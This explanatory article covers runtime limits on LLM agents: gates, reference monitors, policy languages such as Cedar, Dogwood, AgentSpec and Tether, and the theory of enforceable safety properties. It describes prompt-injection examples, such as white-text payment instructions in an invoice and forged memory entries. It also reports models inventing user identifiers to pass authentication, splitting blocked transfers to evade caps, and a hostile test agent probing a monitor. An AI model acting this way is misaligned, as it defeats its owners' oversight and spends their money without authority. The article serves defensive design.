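# Runtime limits on the actions of autonomous agents: how they work and why they are required before deployment

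## What an agent is and what it means to limit its actions

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, with little human direction at each step. Software agents are not new, and many still follow fixed rules. Most current interest is in agents built on large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. Companies now connect these models to email accounts, file systems, databases and payment services.

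A runtime limit is a rule that separate software checks while the agent works, and that can stop, change or hold an action before it takes effect. A spending limit on a bank card is similar, because the issuer's computer declines a payment over the limit whatever the cardholder intended. Computer security researchers worked out the general idea in the early 1970s, for machines that many people shared. The programs being limited have changed since then. An agent takes instructions in ordinary language, cannot reliably tell who wrote them, and acts on other people's systems. A separate question is whether such limits are becoming a condition for letting an agent act at all. The evidence on that comes from fields as different as automata theory and aviation law.

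### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own". Other software carries out the actions, and the two take turns.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes an assistant that handles a user's email and payments with two tools, one that sends a message and one that transfers money. Suppose the user asks it to pay this month's invoices.

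1. The application sends the model the request, along with a description of each tool and the inputs it takes.
2. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names the transfer tool, a recipient and an amount.
3. The application reads the call and runs it, and the money moves.
4. The application adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole thing back to the model, which may reply with another call.
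5. The loop ends when the model produces an ordinary message instead of a call.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs on the same loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control to the user, which is more than most people will read. Once the conversation passes a certain length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items. The model then works from a condensed record of its actions, so a limit that depends on earlier actions needs a record kept elsewhere.

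The natural place for a check is between steps 2 and 3, after the model has asked and before anything has happened. The company deploying the agent does not always control that gap. Anthropic's own servers run some tools, web search and code execution among them, and usually the work is complete by the time the deployer's application sees that the model asked for it. A check inside the application then comes too late. (A search may look harmless, but the query is still text that goes to somebody else.)

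### Action-space and autonomy

Two agents built on the same model can differ in what they can do and in how much they decide for themselves. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the full range of actions the agent can take, given its tools and what it is permitted to do with them. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself how to act, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved.

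IMDA gives the example of a software engineering agent. One version can browse the web and read and modify files, but a person approves each step or the agent has to follow a fixed procedure, so it has a wide action-space and little autonomy. Another version can search and read any file to diagnose a fault without approval. It has considerable autonomy but a narrow action-space, because it cannot change files or reach outside systems.

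An agent's action-space and its autonomy affect risk differently. IMDA lists the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions among the factors that determine how severe a failure would be, and autonomy among those that determine how likely one is. Narrowing the action-space reduces the possible damage even if no one can predict what the model will choose. Reducing autonomy by adding human approvals works only as long as the approver reads the requests, and IMDA warns about alert fatigue.

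The number of tools an agent has is a poor measure of its action-space. A "computer use" agent may have only one tool, control of a screen and keyboard, and still be able to do nearly anything a person could do at that computer. Permissions can also be too coarse. If the assistant's permission covers the transfer tool as a whole, it determines only whether the assistant can move money. It doesn't limit how much or to whom, or account for whether anything has changed since this morning, and these are most of what its owner cares about.

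### The parts of a runtime limit

Ray gives the assistant three policies, which cover a good part of that ground:

- **Privacy:** it never emails text containing private data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
- **Daily cap:** the total it transfers to any one recipient in a day never exceeds a set sum.
- **Revocation:** after the user revokes its access, it sends nothing further.

A policy becomes a runtime limit only when a component, called the gate, checks every proposed action against it and has the power to intervene. Ray's gate decides before the action commits, and it can allow the action, block it or substitute a different one. Many designs also let the gate escalate, holding the action until a person approves or refuses it. *Kairos* (2026), a design for an enforcement layer around agents, adds the easily overlooked requirement that the monitor notify the agent when an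 action is refused. Otherwise the agent may continue as if the action had succeeded, for example by thanking a supplier for accepting a payment that was never sent.

A simple program can check the daily cap. It keeps a running total for each recipient and each day. If $s_{k,w}$ is the amount already sent to recipient $k$ on day $w$, and the agent now proposes to send $v$, the gate allows the transfer only when

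$$s_{k,w} + v \leq c,$$

where $c$ is the cap. With a cap of 500 and 300 already paid in the morning, a transfer of 250 in the afternoon fails the check, although nobody would object to 250 taken alone. The gate therefore needs a trace, an ordered record of the agent's actions so far, or at least the totals drawn from one. It also needs the date from a clock that the agent cannot set. Revocation is easier still, since the gate has to remember only whether the user has withdrawn access. Special rule languages exist for writing such policies, and theorists class all three as "safety properties", roughly, rules whose violation always shows at some definite step.

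Enforcing the privacy policy takes two checks. A program can check whether an address is on the approved list by looking it up. No fixed rule can determine whether a text contains private data, because that depends on what the text means. A program can spot something shaped like a passport number, but a remark that the neighbour upstairs has started chemotherapy has no particular format. The second check therefore needs a judge, either a model or a person, who can wrongly stop an acceptable email (a false block) or let a forbidden one out (a miss). The owner could do without the judge by banning all email to unapproved addresses. A program can enforce that rule exactly, but the rule also stops a lot of harmless mail.

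### Prompts, training, testing and logs

Writing "never pay anyone more than 500 a day" into the assistant's prompt would be much easier, but it only changes what the model is likely to propose. If the model proposes a transfer of 5,000, the application will still run it.

Codex uses both prompts and access controls. Bolin explains that each item in its prompt has a role, such as developer or user, which indicates how much weight the content should have. One item describes the sandbox, a closed-off environment that restricts which files and networks a command can reach. This description is a request, to which the model gives more or less weight, but the sandbox itself is an access control and confines a command even if the model ignores the description. IMDA recommends access controls over prompts because prompt-layer guardrails may be bypassed or "forgotten".

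Attackers often bypass these limits through prompt injection, which is text placed in material the agent reads to make it follow someone else's instructions. An invoice in the assistant's inbox could contain a line in white type with an instruction to pay a different account. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV to approve it for interview. Engineers fixed a similar weakness in database software by making the database treat user input strictly as data. David C doubts that this fix will work for language models, because they have no separate channels for data and instructions and only predict the next token. A memory entry that reads "The user has raised the cap" also looks the same whoever wrote it, and *Instruction Self-Arbitration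 Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) points out that a model cannot verify from the content of its memory whether such a claim of authority is genuine.

Training has made these attacks much harder. Anthropic reported an attack success rate of about 1 per cent for its earlier Claude Opus 4.5 model in browser use, and still called that a meaningful risk. For Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios, and of 2.0 per cent after 15 attempts in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan. This is real progress, but if the scenarios are treated as independent draws, zero in 129 is still consistent with a true rate of up to roughly 2 per cent, and all such figures cover only the attacks that testers tried. The daily cap doesn't depend on the success rate. Even if an injection succeeds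 completely and the assistant proposes 5,000, the gate adds up the total and refuses.

Testing before release has a related weakness that security engineers have long known about. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, considered the "tiger teams" that tried to break into computer systems. A team that got in had found a flaw, but if a team failed, Anderson concluded, the system's security was still unknown. An agent is harder to test than a 1972 operating system in at least one respect, since its inputs include whatever strangers choose to send it.

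A log records an action only after it happens, so its value depends on whether anyone can undo the action. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which it can reschedule, with one that emails outside parties. *Kairos* similarly distinguishes changes to stored data, which software can stage and later discard, from effects on outside parties, which are irreversible once sent. Both of the assistant's tools have effects that are irreversible or nearly so, since a bank may reverse a transfer but nobody should rely on that. A clever attacker can also erase the record of a break-in along with the damage, as Saltzer and Schroeder observed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975).

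### The reference monitor and least privilege

Anderson's panel faced a similar problem, which was how to let people run arbitrary programs on a shared machine when some of those people might be hostile. It proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The report requires that the monitor be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Elsewhere, it adds that nobody should be able to circumvent the monitor.

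Anderson showed how a commercial system of the day, Honeywell's GCOS III, failed these demanding requirements. The hardware checked that each user's program stayed within its own area of memory. But programs called on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with this memory check switched off. The operating system could not itself serve as the monitor, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify.

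An agent can have the same gap. As Bolin described Codex in January 2026, its sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides. The sandbox's policy does not apply to tools that users plug in from outside servers, which have to enforce their own restrictions. A gate that consisted of a large language model would fail the size requirement, because nobody can completely analyse such a model. Ray's design makes the judge's score an input to a gate with fixed logic. The judge can still be wrong, but the rest of the design can be inspected.

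Saltzer and Schroeder called the requirement to check every access "complete mediation", and they were suspicious of systems that save time by reusing the results of earlier checks. Reusing a result can violate the revocation policy. If the gate approves the assistant's session at 9:00 and stores the result, the assistant can still send an email at 10:00 even if the user revoked access at 9:30. Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to list what is permitted rather than what is forbidden, because people are then more likely to notice mistakes. If a legitimate client is missing from the approved list, somebody soon complains about a blocked email, but probably nobody notices when a fraudster is missing from a list of banned addresses.

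Under the principle of least privilege, every program and user should operate with the least access the job requires. An assistant that only answers mail should therefore have no money-transfer tool, and without one it needs no policy on transfers. David C reports a stricter version from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model's privileges should drop to the level of the party whose text it is processing. An assistant reading mail from strangers would then have no access to payments. That is safe, but it defeats the purpose of an assistant meant to pay invoices that arrive by email. Runtime limits apply to the access that remains after least privilege has removed everything the task doesn't need.

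Even a well-built monitor enforces only the policy it has. *Agenra* (2026) describes a language for agent permissions whose checking core has machine-checked proofs. It states that the monitor cannot enforce a rule missing from the policy, and that it will follow a lookup rule to the wrong address if someone has compromised the directory. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* measured a similar gap in an assistant that manages files. An external monitor rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records, and across 1,350 trials it removed no file outside the permitted scope. Because the checks are deterministic, these results confirm that the monitor works as designed but don't estimate how well it would withstand new kinds of attack. In a separate set of 42 trials, 31 ended with the deletion of a file inside the permitted scope, which the monitor had no rule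 against.

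## How a limit is written and enforced at the moment of action

### One tool call through a gate

Suppose the owner of the email and payments assistant sets the daily cap at 1,000 per recipient. The assistant paid a supplier 600 this morning, and the model now proposes to send the same supplier another 500.

1. The software around the model hands the call to the gate instead of running it.
2. The gate reads the tool's name and the arguments: a transfer, this supplier, 500.
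3. It looks up the trace and finds one earlier transfer to the supplier today, for 600.
4. It evaluates the rules. The total would be 600 + 500 = 1,100, which is over the cap.
5. It returns a decision, in this case a block.
6. It logs the decision and sends the agent a message that the transfer did not happen.

A transfer of 300 would have brought the total to 900 and gone through. It would also go through if the model proposed it after the block, because Ray's gate counts only actions that took effect, so a blocked call adds nothing to the total.

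The arguments in step 2 come from the model, so the gate shouldn't rely on them for facts about who is asking. Models have invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks, according to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field. An AWS post about its agent-hosting service, *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, gives the example of a bulk discount for platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The model supplies the quantity, but the customer's tier comes from a login token that the model cannot alter. The gate described in *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) similarly collects facts only from real tool results and the user's own messages, never from the model's statements.

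Several rules may apply to the same call in step 4, and they may conflict. In Cedar, the policy language AWS uses, a call goes ahead only if at least one permit rule covers it and no forbid rule does. The order of the rules makes no difference.

The gate then returns one of four decisions: allow, block, substitute or escalate. A substitute for sending an email might be saving it as a draft. If the gate escalates, the owner's approval must be tied to the exact call. AWS's *Temporal policies*, which documents rules that depend on an agent's earlier actions, includes a rule that allows a sale of shares only if a sale of the same stock and number of shares was approved within the past hour. If the number didn't have to match, an agent could get approval to sell ten shares and then sell a thousand.

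OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source runtime for agents, logs every allow and deny decision with its destination, program and reason so that people can review them later, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*. Rules that depend on past events also need a record, and errors in that record cause errors in enforcement. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that AWS warns users of Dogwood, its extension of Cedar for such rules, that they must have trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage, and must never let one customer's history reach another.

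The model can also use the refusal message to look for a way around the limit. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that models find other unsafe paths after a gate blocks the direct one. If the gate refuses a transfer of 500, the model might propose two transfers of 250. Checking the running total stops this, because the first transfer brings the total to 850 and passes, but the second would bring it to 1,100 and fails. A rule that only forbade single transfers above 400 would let both through.

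### Missing information and changed permissions

A fail-closed gate refuses an action when it cannot complete the check. AWS designed its service to fail closed. The service denies any call that no rule permits. If a policy depends on history, a request without a session identifier fails. If an administrator changes such a policy during a session, the next request in that session also fails, because the recorded history no longer matches the rules.

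The agent then has to start a new session with an empty history. With no approval on record, a rule that requires one blocks the action, but a cap allows a payment because there are no earlier payments to count. If the gate loses the record of the morning's payment of 600, it allows the afternoon's payment of 500, and the supplier receives 1,100. A fail-closed cap therefore has to distinguish a day with no payments from a day with no record, and block payments when the record is missing. As a result, an outage in the record stops every payment, including urgent ones.

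Checking permission only at start-up would fail even if the owner never revoked access, because the agent's own actions can change what it is allowed to do. For example, a transfer of 500 to the supplier is allowed at nine in the morning but forbidden after the agent has sent the 600.

Some systems fix part of the policy at the start. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell locks its file and process rules when it creates the sandbox, but an administrator can change the network rules while the agent runs. The operating system still checks each attempt to open a file against the original rules. An owner who wants to block access to a folder partway through a task has to start a new sandbox.

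### The forms a limit takes

The bluntest limit takes a tool away, or narrows what the tool can reach:

```
tools: read_email, send_email, transfer     # no delete_email
transfer: from account "supplies" only
```

AWS adds a refinement at its gateway. When an agent asks which tools exist, the gateway works out which of them the current policy would always deny and leaves those off the list. A model is unlikely to call a tool it has never heard of, and if it does, the gate still refuses. This works only for actions that are never acceptable. The assistant needs its transfer tool, so its owner has to look at the arguments instead:

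```
allow send_email(to, body) only if to in approved_list
```

Such rules are easy to get wrong, even though they are easy to read. In one of AWS's examples, customers who order at least 50 items get the bulk discount unless the order includes limited-edition products. An editor then limits the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The extra condition makes the rule look stricter, but an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, which it didn't before. AWS's analysis software detects this and labels the new version "more permissive". It does so by translating both versions into formulas and comparing them, which is possible because Cedar has no loops or stored state.

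A counter or cap needs stored state. The payment cap looks like this:

```
on transfer(to, amount):
    paid = ledger.total(to, today)
    if paid is missing: block
    if paid + amount > 1000: block
    otherwise: add amount to ledger, then allow
```

The last line matters because agents can send several calls at once. In an AWS example reported by InfoQ, the cap is 5,000 and three transfers of 2,000 arrive before any of them has settled. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, for a total of 6,000, because none has completed yet. Changing one word so that the rule adds up requests makes it refuse the third. Counting requests has a smaller fault, because AWS's system records a request when it authorises the call. If the bank then rejects the payment, the rule still counts money that never moved, and it may later stop a transfer that was within the cap.

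The choice of comparison also matters when a total exactly equals the cap. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives an example that forbids any transfer that would bring the total to 3,000 or more, so a third transfer of 1,000 fails. The assistant's rule would allow that transfer because it forbids only totals above the cap.

The scope of the record matters more. AWS's counters cover a single session, so 600 in one session and 500 in the next are counted separately and both go through. The caller chooses the session identifier, and AWS says that such a limit is not a security control against a determined caller. The weakness is much smaller if the company's own software sets the identifier and the model cannot change it, but a daily cap still needs a record kept outside the session.

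Rules about order require one action before another:

```
allow refund(customer, amount) only if
    authenticate(customer) succeeded earlier in this session
```

The rule needs the word "succeeded" because a failed login would otherwise count, and it repeats "customer" so that the agent cannot authenticate one customer and refund another. AWS has a similar rule for payments. It permits a transfer only to an account number that a lookup returned within the past hour, so an agent cannot pay an account it made up.

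Rules about the order of actions can also prevent an agent from acting at all. Yu and colleagues had a language model turn written company policies into rules, and the clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in. These included the two login tools, so no conversation could get started. A separate pass in their compiler now checks for rules that block the actions needed to satisfy them.

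AWS also shows how to limit an approval to one use. The rule permits a transfer if none has completed since the latest approval. This appears to have the same flaw as the cap that counts completed transfers. After a single approval, the rule would permit two transfers sent at the same moment, because neither would have completed yet.

A further group of rules concerns where data came from and where it may go. One in the banking tests of Yu and colleagues amounts to this:

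```
allow transfer(to, amount) only if
    to in accounts_user_named or to in payment_history
```

This rule blocks payments to a new account number that an attacker hides in an invoice, however persuasive the surrounding text. It also blocks payment of an honest supplier's first bill. In one test, the user asked the agent to pay a bill from a file, and the gate refused because the correct account number appeared only in that file. An assistant that pays invoices will meet this case every week, so escalating payments to new recipients suits it better than blocking them.

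Finally, the owner can isolate the whole process in a sandbox, so that the operating system confines whatever the agent runs:

```
sandbox:
    read data/, write scratch/
    connect only to the payment gateway
```

Strands Agents, the documentation for a software kit for building agents, describes two ways to use a sandbox. A company can run the entire agent inside the sandbox, or it can keep the agent on its own trusted machines and send only commands and code to the sandbox to run. The kit uses the second arrangement, which keeps a hostile script away from the agent's process and state, but the sandbox then confines only what the agent sends into it.

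### Writing the cap in AgentSpec

Most of these rules can share one format. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, propose a small language in which a rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. The trigger is an event, such as an action that is about to run, a change in the environment or the end of the task. The check is a list of predicates, which are yes-or-no tests, and the rule fires only if all of them come out true. The enforcement is what happens then. The assistant's cap would read:

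```
rule @daily_cap
trigger
    Transfer
check
    exceeds_daily_cap
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

If 600 is on record and the agent proposes to transfer 500, the predicate is true and the agent has to wait for its owner's confirmation. If it proposes 300, the predicate is false and the transfer runs. The rules specify which calls to stop, so a call that matches no rule goes ahead, including a call to a new tool that somebody forgot to write a rule for. AWS's service blocks such calls by default.

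AgentSpec offers four enforcements, which only partly match the four decisions. `user_inspection` escalates, and `invoke_action` runs a predefined action, as a substitution would. `stop` ends the whole task, so one oversized invoice would leave the remaining invoices unpaid. `llm_self_examine` notifies the model that it has broken a rule and lets it plan something else. This is the closest of the four to an ordinary block, although the same model produces the new plan.

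The rule is short because it leaves the calculation to `exceeds_daily_cap`, a Python function that a programmer or a language model has to write. The function's inputs are the user's request and the record of the current run, so it has to look up the day's total in a ledger. Someone who reads only the rule can't tell whether the function compares that total with 1,000 or 10,000.

Rule languages trade off the ability to refer to earlier actions against ease of analysis. AWS argues that general-purpose languages such as Python are too hard to analyse for this purpose. A Cedar rule contains its whole condition, so software can check it, but it cannot refer to earlier actions. Dogwood rules can, but InfoQ reports that the rules that do so lose Cedar's formal analysis. AWS gives this loss as its reason for making Dogwood a separate language.

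### Following data from file to file

Rules about data are the hardest to write from a list of permitted actions. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, show why with a coding agent that works near a sensitive file, `data/servers.csv`, which contains a company's inventory. The agent may read the inventory for local checks, and may upload a harmless status report to GitHub, but it must never send the inventory there. It proposes three commands:

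```
upload scratch/report.txt to GitHub              # step 1
copy data/servers.csv to scratch/report.txt      # step 2
upload scratch/report.txt to GitHub              # step 3
```

Steps 1 and 3 are the same command, but step 1 should pass and step 3 should fail, because by step 3 the report contains the inventory. A gate that checks only the current command has to allow both or block both.

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy in three existing systems. Their OpenShell version lets the agent read `data/`, read and write `scratch/`, and connect to GitHub. All three steps satisfy those rules, since none of the rules check which file an upload's contents came from. Their Cedar version permits uploads of the report and forbids uploads from `data/`. Step 3 uploads the report, so it passes too.

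Dogwood does better because it keeps a record of the agent's past actions. A rule can forbid the upload if the agent copied the inventory into the same file within the past 24 hours, the longest period AWS's service allows. For this to work, the agent's file tools must include the source and destination of each copy in the record. If the agent uses a general command line instead, the record contains only the text of each command. The rule then has to include the exact copying command, and a different command that does the same thing gets past it.

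Even with suitable tools, the agent can copy the inventory to a temporary file first and then copy that file to the report. Catching this takes a second rule, and three copies take a third. If there are $m$ kinds of action that can copy data, catching every chain of up to $k$ steps takes

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} m^j$$

patterns. With three kinds of action and chains of up to four steps, that makes 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120. AWS's hosted service accepts at most 25 history-based policies per engine, with three history operators in each, so they would not fit. A single catch-all rule could instead block the upload of any file written after the agent read the inventory. It catches chains of any length, but it also stops a report copied from a public template.

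| Policy | Clean report | After one copy | After two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenShell, lists of paths and hosts | allows | allows | allows |
| Cedar, list of permitted uploads | allows | allows | allows |
| Dogwood, rule for one copy | allows | blocks for 24 hours | allows |
| Dogwood, catch-all rule | allows | blocks for 24 hours | blocks for 24 hours |
| Tether | allows | blocks | blocks |

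Tether's developers wrote the competing policies themselves, and an expert in one of the other systems might write better ones. However, AWS's own documentation confirms the 24-hour window.

Tether attaches a label to each file and updates the labels as data moves. In a simple version the labels run from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. When the agent copies a source $s$ to a destination $d$, the new label of $d$ is

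$$\sigma'(d) = \sigma(s) \sqcup \mathrm{loc}(d),$$

where $\sigma(s)$ is the source's label, $\mathrm{loc}(d)$ is the label of the destination folder, and $\sqcup$ picks the more restrictive of the two. The inventory starts as Sensitive, so step 2 makes the report Sensitive as well. One rule, which allows uploads only of Public files, then passes step 1 and blocks step 3. It would also block step 3 after ten copies, and it leaves the report from the public template alone.

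The labels are only as good as the information about what each command does, and the text of a command is a poor guide to that. A call to run a Python script, for example, reveals very little about the script. Tether therefore runs the command before deciding whether to permit it:

1. It starts the command in a disposable layer over the file system, so that changes do not reach the real files.
2. It records the command's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system, and holds outgoing network requests at a proxy.
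3. It translates this activity into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as read, copy and upload.
4. It checks these actions against the policy and the current labels.
5. If the policy permits all of them, Tether makes the file changes real and forwards the network requests. Otherwise it discards them.

Sistla and colleagues proved several properties of the policy engine in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Adding a permissive rule cannot cancel a local denial, the order of the rules has no effect, and a denied action leaves the labels unchanged. They also proved seven guarantees about the specific policy they tested. One is that if a permitted run starts without Secret data, none ever enters the agent's working memory, however long the run is.

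These proofs cover only the abstract actions, not whether step 3 translated the system calls correctly. The developers tested the translation separately, using automatically generated chains of file operations and a hostile agent that tried to bypass the monitor on ten tasks. The agent's success rate fell from 40 per cent to zero over three versions as the developers fixed gaps such as a missing case for hard links (second names for the same file).

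On two sets of recorded coding tasks, Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs within its scope. It also blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless ones, a false-block rate of 4.7 per cent. Fifty of those blocks stopped edits to protected system files that the task had not asked for, some of which a cautious owner might have wanted to stop. Another 17 came from commands such as a search of the whole disk. Tether cannot detect which of the opened files the agent used, so it treats the secret ones as read and blocks what follows. A model judge built into Anthropic's coding agent, in its default setting, blocked 91.6 per cent of the same attacks, with a false-block rate of 9.7 per cent.

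The perfect score excludes runs with background processes or database queries, which Tether can so far only block entirely. It also excludes attacks that break no rule about data flow, such as malicious code written into a file the agent is allowed to edit. By the developers' count, 28.2 per cent of runs in one benchmark and 22.1 per cent in the other require somebody or something to judge the content. The developers also refined the policy by testing drafts on benchmark runs, so a company that writes its own will probably see more false blocks at first.

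Sistla and colleagues say the tracing tool slowed their experiments significantly, but they give no figure. When the tracing timed out, they counted the run as allowed, whereas a fail-closed system would have blocked it. This affected only one harmful run, which had already triggered a block.

### Where to put the gate

A company can enforce a limit inside the agent's own framework, at a gateway between the agent and its tools, in the operating system, or in the service that carries out the action. The choice affects what information is available when enforcing the limit and how an agent could get around it.

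Wang and colleagues built AgentSpec into LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, where it can intervene before an action, after a result comes back and when the task ends. A gate inside the framework has the most context, including the user's request and the record of the run so far, but it has less information about code the agent writes and then runs. One AgentSpec rule checks the text of a Python program for requests to websites outside an approved list, and its designers accept that tracing the data through the program would be more accurate. A gate in the framework also runs on the same machine as the agent, so an agent that can edit files there may be able to edit the gate.

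A gateway moves the check to a separate service. AWS argues that the model's output cannot alter the gateway and that auditors can read all the rules in one place instead of searching the code of every tool. The gateway receives the name and arguments of each call, the caller's identity and, with Dogwood, the session's history. It receives no information about what a tool does afterwards, so a call to a general "run this command" tool reveals almost nothing about what the tool will do.

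A gateway also controls only the traffic that passes through it. If the assistant has a command line and can find the password for the payment service, it can contact the service directly. Network design can leave gaps too. AWS's history-based rules do not cover requests between a gateway and an agent runtime in different accounts or regions. If a request passes through a company's own equipment, the rules stop applying unless that equipment forwards a special token.

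Limits enforced by the operating system are harder to avoid, because every program on the machine needs it to open a file or a connection. NVIDIA also advertises that agents run in OpenShell unmodified, which a framework gate can't offer. But the operating system only handles files and connections, so payments of 300 and 3,000 to the bank's server may be indistinguishable at that level, especially when the traffic is encrypted. Tether so far decrypts web traffic only for the simulated services in its experiments. A sandbox also can't control tools that run on another company's computers. A flaw in the operating system's core could let a program escape the sandbox entirely, and Tether's developers exclude such attacks from their guarantees.

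The receiving service is the one place that every route leads to. If the bank enforces the cap of 1,000, the cap applies whether a payment comes through the gateway, from a script or in a new session, and payments the owner makes by hand count toward it too. But the bank lacks the context to tell whether the owner asked for a payment or a line of white text in an invoice prompted it. Owners can also set only the limits that a service offers, and some services offer none. Yu and colleagues note that in permissive environments a tool carries out a call even when it violates the policy.

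These places work well together because their weaknesses differ. For the assistant, the bank or a gateway with a lasting ledger can enforce the cap, and a gate that can read the body of an email can enforce the privacy rule. A sandbox that permits connections only to the gateway then stops the assistant from connecting directly to the payment service, which would otherwise be the easiest way around the gateway.

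## What theory shows about which limits can be enforced

### Safety and liveness

The assistant's three policies all forbid something. Its owner presumably also wants some things to happen, such as suppliers getting paid, but a gate is much worse at making things happen than at preventing them. Following a 1977 paper by Leslie Lamport, computer scientists call the first kind of requirement a safety property, which requires that nothing bad ever happens, and the second a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens.

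The daily cap is a safety property. If the assistant sends a supplier 1,100 under a cap of 1,000, anyone who reads the log can point to the transfer that broke the rule, and nothing the assistant does afterwards can mend it. Formally, a policy $P$ is the set of endless traces it permits. It is a safety property if every trace $x$ outside $P$ has some length $n$ for which

$$x_{\le n}\,y \notin P \quad \text{for every continuation } y,$$

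where $x_{\le n}$ is the first $n$ actions of the trace. Theorists call that opening stretch a bad prefix, because no continuation can rescue it.

"The assistant eventually pays every invoice its owner approves" is a liveness property. No finite trace violates it, because even if an invoice has sat unpaid for a year, the assistant could still pay it tomorrow. Adding a deadline, such as "within 30 days", makes it a safety property, since a violation then happens at a definite moment.

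Some requirements are neither, because they don't concern single traces. Suppose the owner wants the assistant's emails to reveal nothing about her health. Checking this requires comparing them with the emails the assistant would have written if she were well, but a monitor has only the emails the assistant actually wrote. It therefore has to enforce a stricter rule, as Tether does with its labels, and will wrongly block some emails.

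### Monitors that can only halt a program

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate the program when its next step would break the policy. Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

A monitor has a record of what the program has done but no information about what it will do. It can't allow a violation on the assumption that a later step will correct it, because the program might stop before that step. It must also intervene in a forbidden run after a finite number of steps, if it is to intervene at all. So for a limit to be enforceable, every violation must show up in a finite trace.

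Schneider described the monitors as simple machines that move between states. One enforces the rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. It starts in the state "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. The second state has no transition for sending, so the monitor halts the program if it tries to send a message. The same machine, with its states renamed, can enforce the assistant's revocation policy.

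Not every safety property is enforceable, though. A monitor can't enforce the 30-day deadline, because time keeps passing after it halts the assistant, and a halted assistant can't make the payment. Schneider's example was a rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a set number of seconds. If the rule counts the program's steps instead, a monitor can enforce it by halting the program, which stops the count, but the person waiting for the resource is no better off.

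Several monitors of this kind can run side by side, each with its own rule. The program must then satisfy all of the rules, so the owner can add a revocation policy without changing the cap. Making a rule stricter never causes a violation. At the extreme, a monitor that forbids everything enforces every safety property, which suggests that "no violations" is not enough as a definition of success.

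### Monitors that can hold actions back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, completed the definition of enforcement by requiring a monitor to be both sound, meaning that its output always obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the behaviour of a program that already complies. They also described monitors with more powers than Schneider's, which are truncation automata and can only halt the program. A suppression automaton can also drop single actions, an insertion automaton can add some, and an edit automaton can do both.

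How much these powers help depends on how strictly one reads "preserves". If the monitor must pass along each action of a compliant program before considering the next, all four kinds enforce exactly the safety properties, at least for a program that might do anything in any order. If the monitor may delay actions, as long as the overall effect is equivalent, the edit automaton can enforce any property of finite runs that a computer can check. It does this by suppressing everything the program does until the run so far complies with the policy, then reinserting the suppressed actions.

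Ligatti and colleagues illustrate this with a market where customers take apples and pay for them, in either order. The automaton holds back a payment until the customer takes the number of apples paid for, then emits both actions together. If the customer never takes the apples, the automaton never emits the payment. In 2005, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker extended the analysis to infinite runs, where edit automata can enforce what they call infinite renewal properties. Roughly, these require a run to keep returning to a point where everything so far complies.

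An edit automaton may need a lot of memory for the actions it holds. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) notes that an edit automaton with a fixed number of states can enforce only some of the properties that a finite machine can recognise. Delay is the bigger problem for agents. Ligatti and colleagues observe that the strict reading is usually the right one for interactive programs, where an action has to return a value before the program continues. An agent built on a language model is such a program, because the model needs the result of each tool call to choose the next one. If a gate holds back a bank transfer, it has no bank reference to return to the model, and returning an invented one would be worse than returning none.

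### What a gate can enforce when actions are irreversible

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, the July 2026 paper that introduced the email and payments assistant, Ray asks which policies a gate can enforce both soundly and transparently if it can't take an action back later.

A gate can enforce only those safety properties that it can check with its memory and the facts supplied to it. A bigger computer may allow more elaborate checks, but it doesn't let the gate enforce properties other than safety. Neither does making random choices or substituting one action for another.

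The formal version needs careful definitions. A gate is sound if, whatever the agent proposes, the actions that take effect never contain a bad prefix. It is transparent if, whenever the proposed actions comply with the policy throughout, the gate changes none of them at any step. Let $\mathrm{Good}(P)$ be the set of finite traces that contain no bad prefix. Then for any policy $P$ that permits at least one trace,

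$$P \text{ is enforceable} \iff P \text{ is a safety property and } \mathrm{Good}(P) \in \mathrm{RA}[\mathcal{T};\Pi].$$

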